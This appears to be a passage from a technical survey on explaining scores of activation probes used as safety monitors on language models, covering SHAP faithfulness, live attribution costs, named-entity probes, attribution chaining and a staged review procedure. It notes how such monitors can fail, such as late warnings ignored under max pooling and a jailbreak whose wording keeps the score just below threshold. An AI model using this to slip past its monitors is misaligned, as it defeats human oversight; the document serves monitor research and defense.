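### Agreement between methods is not a test

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) gives a reason not to trust attribution methods just because they highlight the same tokens. Unlike the previous studies, it attributes the score of a real probe, but to sparse features rather than tokens. The probes read features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and predict whether a film review is positive. SHAP, one of the methods the paper compares, estimates Shapley values relative to a set of ordinary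 examples.

For a linear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input all give feature *j* the same value, $w_j(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$, if they start from the feature's average $\bar{x}_j$. To compare the methods, the researchers therefore also trained a probe with one hidden layer on 116 features. For this probe, the rank correlations among the three methods were between 0.42 and 0.80, but the probe's weights had a correlation of at most 0.04 with any of them. A weight shows how strongly a feature would count if it were active, while an attribution also depends on how active the feature is. The size of the first-layer weights also doesn't account for the second layer's effect. Ranking features by probe weight is therefore a poor way to find which ones contributed most to a particular score.

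Xie and Al-Moubayed then changed the features inside the model and measured the effect. For the probe with a hidden layer, the size of this effect correlated at only about 0.28 with the SHAP and integrated gradients values, and the attributions did not reliably predict its direction. They conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness.

The conclusion is right, but these correlations don't show that the attributions were wrong about the probe, because the researchers measured the effect on the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word, not on the probe score. For the linear probe, SHAP's values add up exactly to the difference between the probe's score and its average score, so they are correct by construction. Even so, their correlation was 0.256 with the size of the effect on the next word and −0.054 with its direction. These low correlations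 can come from the difference between what a probe reads and what the model uses, from averaging the attributions over sentences, or from the way the researchers changed the features. Testing the attributions themselves requires reading the probe again after the change, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* does.

Another of their experiments used pairs of sentences with a known difference. When the researchers added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP had an AUROC of 0.792 for identifying the features whose activation had changed. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.520, close to guessing. The same limitation applies to tokens. If a politeness probe gives a request a low score because it lacks the word "please", the low score can't be attributed to any token in the request. One has to compare the request with a version that contains the word.

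### A wrong attribution or a bad probe

When a heat map highlights words unrelated to the property the probe is meant to detect, either the attribution is wrong or the probe depends on those words. Removing them and running the probe again usually shows which explanation is right.

| Highlighted words | Effect of removing them on the probe score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for the property | Large drop | The attribution is right, and so is the probe's use of these words |
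| Poor evidence for the property | Large drop | The attribution is right, but the probe relies on a shortcut |
| Either | Little change alone, large drop together with similar words | The words are redundant |
| Either | Little change, even together with similar words | The attribution is wrong |

"Large" and "little" are relative to the effect of removing random words. The false alarm about the food delivery belongs in the second row. An attribution that gives "emergency" a high value is correct, but the probe is wrong, because an emergency exit door doesn't indicate a high-stakes conversation.

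One can't judge an attribution by whether the highlighted words make sense. If a probe relies mostly on punctuation, a correct attribution would look like noise, while a method that always highlights alarming words would look convincing. Deleting words and reading the probe again would also be a better test of Popovič and Färber's conclusion that their probes don't rely mainly on characteristic words.

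One text can reveal a shortcut, but measuring how common the shortcut is requires many texts. Subramanian and colleagues compiled a list of dangerous words and phrases to check whether their classifier depended on them. The list alone was a poor detector, flagging 59.3% of unsafe conversations and 50.0% of harmless ones at its most sensitive setting. Deleting only words that were not on the list changed 46.2% of the classifier's decisions, almost as many as the 48.4% that changed when any word could be deleted. The classifier therefore doesn't rely mainly on obvious danger words. It may still depend on other features of the wording, since rephrasing the user's turns lowered its F1 for finding the right turns from 61.9 to 46.9.

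Xie and Al-Moubayed compared their linear probe with a classifier that only counts words from a sentiment list. The word counter was right in 62.9% of cases and the probe in 76.1%, so the probe must use something beyond the listed words. But it could still rely on those words for many of its correct answers, and only deleting them from individual texts would show whether it does.

If the attribution is right and the probe relies on a shortcut, the solution is to retrain the probe with examples in which the word appears without the property, such as harmless messages about emergency exits and fire drills. A different attribution method won't help. After retraining, deleting "emergency" from new messages of this kind should hardly change the score, while deleting it from a call for an ambulance may still lower it.

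## Attributing probe scores while text is being generated

Some monitors, such as Anthropic's, score every token while the model is still replying. Each step produces a new score to explain, and each word the model writes becomes a source token for the next score. Attribution therefore takes more compute, and what it has to explain also changes.

### What live attribution costs

Suppose a text has *N* source tokens and a reviewer wants to explain the probe score at *T* positions. Once the text is complete, removing source tokens one at a time takes about *N* reruns, regardless of *T*, because each rerun gives new scores at all later positions. Using gradients takes *T* backward passes, because each pass covers all source tokens but only one score. Explaining a single alarm in a long conversation therefore takes far less compute with gradients.

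Measuring the effect of removing each token during generation requires continuing *N* altered copies of the text alongside the original, one for each removed token. Each copy needs its own key-value cache, because removing a token changes the keys and values at all later positions. Llama-3.1-8B stores about 131 KB of keys and values per token, or 131 MB for a text of 1,000 tokens. A thousand altered copies would take up to 131 GB, or about half that if they share the cache for the text before the removed token.

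Computing gradients during generation requires a backward pass at every step, and serving software normally discards the activations needed for it. For a 500-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt, recomputing the activations at each step means processing about 625,000 token positions instead of 1,500, and the backward passes process about 625,000 more. Keeping the activations avoids the repeated forward passes but takes far more memory than the key-value cache.

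| Method | Completed text | Live, for each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Removing single tokens | About *N* reruns | *N* extra tokens to process, with *N* extra caches |
| Gradients | 1 forward and *T* backward passes | 1 backward pass through the text so far |
| Direct contributions | 1 forward pass that also outputs the attention weights | 1 attention weight per head and source position |

Splitting the score into direct contributions takes much less computation. A source position's value score (its contribution at full attention) doesn't change once the model has processed that position, so one can calculate it once per head and store it. Each new token then only requires multiplying the attention weights by the stored value scores and adding the products. With 32 layers of 32 heads and a text of 10,000 tokens, there are about 10 million weights per new token, or 20 MB at two bytes each.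 The arithmetic is about 0.1% of the computation an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process one token.

Storing all these weights for a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 20 GB. But if the software immediately sums the products over all heads, it only has to keep one number per source token, or about 20 KB per step.

Getting the attention weights is harder. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention combine the softmax and the weighted average into one operation, which processes the text in small blocks and never stores the full set of weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recompute the weights they need from saved hidden states. Another option is to save the queries at each scored position, since the keys are already in the cache, and calculate the weights later for only the positions someone wants to explain. For the model in this example, the queries take about 262 KB per position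 instead of 20 MB.

If the explanation can wait until the reply ends, saving the text is enough. Running the model on that text again with teacher forcing reproduces all hidden states and attention weights, apart from small rounding differences.

### Labelling names as the model writes

Reading a probe at every step is a solved problem by comparison. *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (Popovič and Färber, 2024) presents EMBER, a system that finds names in text as a model generates it and labels them by type, such as person, place or organisation. One probe reads the hidden state at each token and predicts a type. A second probe reads the attention weights between tokens and predicts which tokens belong to the same name. EMBER then gives the whole name the type predicted at its last token, where the model has seen the most context.

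Both probes are necessary. In validation on news articles, the probe on GPT-2 XL's hidden states alone reached an F1 of 71.1%, and adding the attention probe raised it to 90.5%. On the test set, EMBER reached 85.1%, compared with 94.6% for the best specialised system.

EMBER's main advantage is speed. GPT-2 XL took 28.12 milliseconds per token without it and 28.39 with it. Running a separate recognition model after each token took 49.96 milliseconds, partly because that model has to reprocess the whole text. EMBER only has to label the new token, since the earlier hidden states don't change.

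This also shows that a monitor can read attention weights during generation with little slowdown, at least for short texts. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so EMBER never needs more than about 1.2 million weights per step. The slowdown could be larger for a text of 10,000 tokens or more.

EMBER did worse on text generated by the model. The researchers had GPT-2 XL continue 50 news texts by 100 tokens each and labelled the names by hand. EMBER found 79.1% of the names in the original texts but only 65.0% in the continuations. The separate model's recall fell by just 2.3 points, so harder text explains little of the drop. The researchers traced the drop entirely to the attention probe. After they retrained that probe on generated text, recall was 72.1% on the continuations and 73.6% on the originals.

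They conclude that attention weights differ substantially between generated text and other text. The finding comes from one old model and a small test, but it is relevant to any method that learns from attention weights, such as AT2. Anyone using such a method on a model's replies should train it on replies. The split into direct contributions adds no learned parameters to those of the probe, so only the probe might need retraining.

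A newer system, *ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025), doesn't need the model's attention weights. It is a trained detector that uses its own small query and key matrices to compare hidden states from a single early layer. It has 274,000 parameters and takes about as much computation as one additional attention head. On 13 datasets it found 93% of the labelled names and terms. The paper estimates its precision at about 90%, based on a language model's judgements corrected using human labels. ToMMeR only finds names and does not classify them. The paper says it could run during generation with almost no delay, but cites EMBER for this rather than measuring it.

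### Evidence that comes after the score

In the sentence "Harry Potter is a book title", the name refers to a book. But a probe that reads the hidden state at "Potter" will probably label it as a person, because that state depends only on the tokens up to that point. Although a reader would use the words "book title" to correct the label, those words can't affect the score at "Potter", so every correct attribution method gives them a score of zero.

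Waiting for later tokens helps in some cases. After "New York", the best label is a place, but the text may continue with "Film Festival", which makes it an event. EMBER and ToMMeR both use information from the token after a possible name to decide whether the name has ended, which delays the decision by one token. No fixed delay is long enough for every sentence, and Popovič and Färber expect more errors in languages that more often put the relevant context after the name.

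The same problem affects safety monitors. Suppose a model writes "Mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas, so never use them together." A probe for dangerous instructions may give a high score at "gas" and a low one at "together". With max pooling, the reply's overall score is its highest token score, so the later warning cannot lower it. An attribution of that score will highlight "bleach" and "ammonia" but not the warning. This correctly explains the score at "gas", but a reviewer who sees only the attribution could misjudge the reply.

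A monitor can instead wait until the end of the sentence and score the text again before raising an alarm. By then the user may have read the sentence, unless the software holds back the last few words. The fill-in-the-blanks prompt that Popovič and Färber used for relations avoids late evidence, but only because the complete text already exists.

### The model's own words as sources

A prompt token can influence a later probe score in two ways. Attention can carry its information into the hidden state that the probe reads. The prompt token can also change which word the model writes, and that word then becomes a source token that influences the score.

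Suppose a user writes "Give my brother a roast" and the model replies "Pathetic loser." A toxicity probe applied at the full stop will get much of its score from "loser". An attribution that ends at "loser" is correct about the score, but it doesn't show that the model generated the word because the user asked for a roast.

Gradients can't trace the influence of "roast" through the choice of the word "loser". A tiny change to the embedding of "roast" slightly changes the probability of "loser" but almost never changes which word the software picks, so that step has no useful derivative. The gradient still includes any influence that attention carried directly from "roast" into the hidden states.

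This matters most when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. One of the datasets in the next study includes questions such as how many letters are between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. Once the model has written "Martha" in its reasoning, it can count the letters without looking at the passage about the film again, so attributing only the final answer might miss the sentence that names the director.

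### Chaining attributions through the reply

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use a method called CAGE to trace an output back through the text the model generated. Most earlier methods attribute each word of the answer to all earlier tokens, then discard the attributions to generated tokens and add up the rest. CAGE keeps those attributions and traces them further back.

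It starts with any method that can attribute one generated token to the tokens before it, such as integrated gradients or removal. CAGE runs this method for every generated token, sets negative values to zero and divides each token's values by their sum. This gives a matrix *A* in which $A_{t,i}$ is the share of token *i* in the choice of token *t*, and the shares for each generated token add up to 1. The total share of prompt token *p* in generated token *t* is then

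$$R_t(p) = A_{t,p} + \sum_{g<t} A_{t,g}\,R_g(p)$$

where the sum covers all earlier generated tokens *g*. The first term is the direct share. The other terms pass on the share of each generated token to the prompt tokens behind it. Solving this for all tokens at once gives $A(I-A)^{-1}$, the same sum over all paths that Ameisen and colleagues use to prune feature graphs. The totals over the prompt tokens also add up to 1.

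Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with two Llama and two Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and five attribution methods. They attributed sentences rather than tokens. In the first test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured what fraction of the relevant sentences got between 0.5 and 1.5 times an even split of the attribution. CAGE did better than the unchained version in 17 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 40% and at most 134%.

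The improvement depended on the underlying method. When single sentences were removed, coverage rose from 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44. With integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B, coverage fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151. The highest coverage in any comparison was 0.635, so even then more than a third of the relevant sentences received far too much or too little attribution. The test also assumes that the model depends equally on all relevant sentences, which may not be true.

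The second test deleted prompt sentences in order of their attribution and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by averages of 11% to 16%, although many of the comparisons share the same texts and some differences are tiny (0.184 compared with 0.185, for example).

Similar methods exist for other settings. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect contributions in models that answer questions about images, where part of an image can influence the answer through the written reasoning. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces answers back through earlier turns in conversations with AI agents. Chaining raised the F1 for finding links between turns by 23 to 44 percentage points when the underlying method was average attention or AT2. Two steps back from the answer, the unchained version gave a non-zero score to fewer than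 20% of the true source turns, while the chained version did so for more than 50% at every distance.

In the same study, chaining also helped a method that compares only the meaning of the turns, without using the model's internals. The share of sources found rose from 58.5% to 80.7% on one dataset and from 39.8% to 76.5% on the other. Much of the benefit may therefore come from following the structure of the conversation. Following that structure helps find where information came from, but it is weaker evidence about what the model used.

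### A chain that ends at a probe

CAGE and Tokengeist were tested on the model's output, but the chain could end at a probe score instead. The following numbers are made up for illustration. The example uses the toxicity probe that reads the full stop after "Pathetic loser." and leaves out all unimportant words.

| What the row explains | "brother" (*p*₁) | "roast" (*p*₂) | "Pathetic" (*g*₁) | "loser" (*g*₂) |
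|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of "Pathetic" | 0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Choice of "loser" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |
| Probe score, direct shares | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Probe score, after chaining | 0.28 | 0.72 | – | – |

"Brother" keeps its direct share of 0.2 and gets 0.8 × 0.1 through "loser", for a total of 0.28. "Roast" has no direct share, but it gets 0.8 × 0.4 through "loser" and 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.0 through "Pathetic" and then "loser", for a total of 0.72.

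The table combines two kinds of attribution. The first two rows show why the model produced its words, so they need a method that attributes output logits. The third row splits a probe score into parts, such as direct contributions. A token's row stays the same as the text grows, so a live system can store the prompt totals for each finished word and only combine them for the next one, though it still has to run the attribution method for every word.

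The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **No token opposes the score.** CAGE removes negative values because multiplying them repeatedly made the totals change sign and grow out of control. But the probe's own row enters the chain only once, so it could keep its signs and its original scale. With direct contributions of −0.5 from "brother" and 2.0 from "loser", the chained values would be −0.3 and 1.8, which still add up to 1.5. This variant is untested.
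- **The shares account for the whole score.** Direct contributions leave out the MLPs and the probe's constant. If these supply half the score, the totals of 0.28 and 0.72 describe only the other half.
- **The position of "loser" matters only because of the word itself.** By the time the probe reads it, attention has also moved information from "roast" to that position. The chain treats the full 0.8 as an effect of choosing the word. A more careful version would first trace the score back to the embeddings and then chain only the part that reaches the embedding of "loser".
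- **What influenced the choice of word also influenced the score.** "Brother" may have made the model write "loser" rather than "witch". If both words are equally toxic, this influence makes no difference to the probe, but the chain credits "brother" anyway.
- **Earlier tokens fully determine each word.** The shares for "loser" add up to 1 even if the software picked it by chance with a probability of 5%.

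The last two assumptions make it risky to treat chained shares as measures of how much each prompt token caused an alarm. The shares are better suited to suggesting which tokens to test.

### Keeping the reply or writing it again

There are two ways to test a prompt token when the model has already replied. One can keep the reply fixed with teacher forcing and measure the probe score again, or one can have the model write a new reply. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, the two effects of removing token *j* are

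$$E_{\mathrm{fixed}}(j) = s(x,y) - s(x_{\setminus j},y)$$

$$E_{\mathrm{new}}(j) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim P(\cdot\mid x_{\setminus j})}\big[s(x_{\setminus j},y')\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over replies that the model might write. The first effect includes only what the hidden states carry from the prompt to the probe. The second also includes the choice of words.

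Replacing "roast" with "toast" in the prompt can affect the toxicity score very differently depending on whether the reply is kept fixed or regenerated. If the reply is still "Pathetic loser.", the score may hardly change, or it could rise, since an insult is worse when the user asked for a toast. If the model writes a new reply, it will probably say something kind, and the score will fall sharply.

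A reviewer needs to keep the reply fixed to find out what triggered an alarm on an existing text, but needs to generate new replies to find out whether a differently worded prompt would have avoided it.

Generating new replies takes more computation and gives noisier results. Their tokens don't line up with those of the original reply, so the comparison has to use a pooled score or the score at a fixed event, such as the end of the reply. If the scores of individual replies have a standard deviation of 1.5, 50 replies to each prompt estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.3. That is precise enough to detect the effect of "roast" but probably not that of "brother".

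Between the two tests is a measure of how much a prompt token raised the probability of the reply the model actually wrote. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define it as

$$A_j = \log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{\sum_v P(v\mid x_{\setminus j})\,P(y\mid x_{j\to v})}$$

Here *v* runs through every token in the vocabulary, and $x_{j\to v}$ is the prompt with *v* in place of token *j*. The measure weights each replacement by how plausible it is given the rest of the prompt, which avoids having to choose a single neutral word. Although the reply stays fixed, the measure reflects the choice of words in it, because it shows how much less likely the same reply would have been with token *j* replaced. It should be large for "roast", even though the fixed-reply effect on the probe is small.

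One could average a probe score over plausible replacements in the same way. Averaging over all 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would require a run for each, so in practice one would use only the most plausible replacements.

When a model writes new text after a removal, that text can also hide the removal's effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) studies which sentences in a model's written reasoning affect its answer. It replaces a sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and compares the distribution of answers with the original one. The model often brings the removed idea back a few sentences later, so the answer stays the same and the sentence looks unimportant. The study therefore also counts how many interventions it takes before the idea stops reappearing, and measures the effect when the idea is absent from the entire text.

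*Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a related difficulty. Some sentences follow so closely from the preceding text that the model writes nearly the same sentence when it generates a replacement, so we learn little about what a different sentence would do. This happens more with calculations than with plans or recalled facts. The solution is to count only replacements that differ in meaning.

Both problems would also affect tests of a probe. If someone deletes "Pathetic" from the reply but the model still writes "loser" or adds another insult in the next sentence, the score for the whole reply may not fall. A single edit would then understate how much the score depends on insults.

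### A staged procedure

Explaining every score during generation would be too expensive and would mostly explain scores that nobody needs to look at. A more practical approach is to increase the effort only after the probe fires:

1. **Score every token.** The software applies the probe at each position and keeps the scores. It also saves the queries up to the probe's layer, so that it can recalculate attention weights later.
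2. **Wait for late evidence.** When a score exceeds the threshold, the software holds back the text and scores it again at the end of the sentence. If the first score was high enough to stop the reply immediately, it can skip this step.
3. **Split the flagged score.** The software calculates the direct contributions and lists the top positive and negative sources next to the MLP remainder and the constant. One backward pass gives a second list, which can include tokens whose information reached the probe through other positions.
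4. **Confirm the top sources.** It removes them one at a time and then together, while keeping the reply fixed. It also removes random tokens of the same kind for comparison.
5. **Look behind generated tokens.** If the main source is a word the model wrote, a chain can suggest which prompt tokens led to it. New replies to an altered prompt can test the suggestion.

The confirmation step needs few runs because the list of sources is short. Five sources require five single removals, one joint removal and six matched random removals, for a total of 12 runs up to the probe's layer. Testing every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take 10,000 runs. If the probe fires at several positions in the same reply, the same runs give new scores at all of them.

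Some evidence supports the individual steps of the staged procedure, but the combination is untested, and it would miss several kinds of source. In the sentence about John, a procedure without the gradient list might test only the comma, confirm no source and never test "hates". A token that only determines where the heads attend may be absent from both lists. If ten slurs are each enough to trigger an alarm and the list includes only five of them, removing those five together will still leave the score high.

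The first selection is less reliable in long conversations, where attribution methods can assign most of the total attribution to irrelevant tokens. One can instead remove whole paragraphs or turns first, then search within those whose removal changes the probe's score. This takes more runs than testing a short list of tokens, but it doesn't depend on the attribution being right.

The procedure also starts only when the probe fires. If a jailbreak contains words that push the score just below the threshold, the procedure produces no attribution, although those words would have large negative values. To find such cases, one can run the split on a random sample of unflagged positions, especially those just below the threshold, and look at the tokens that lowered the score most.
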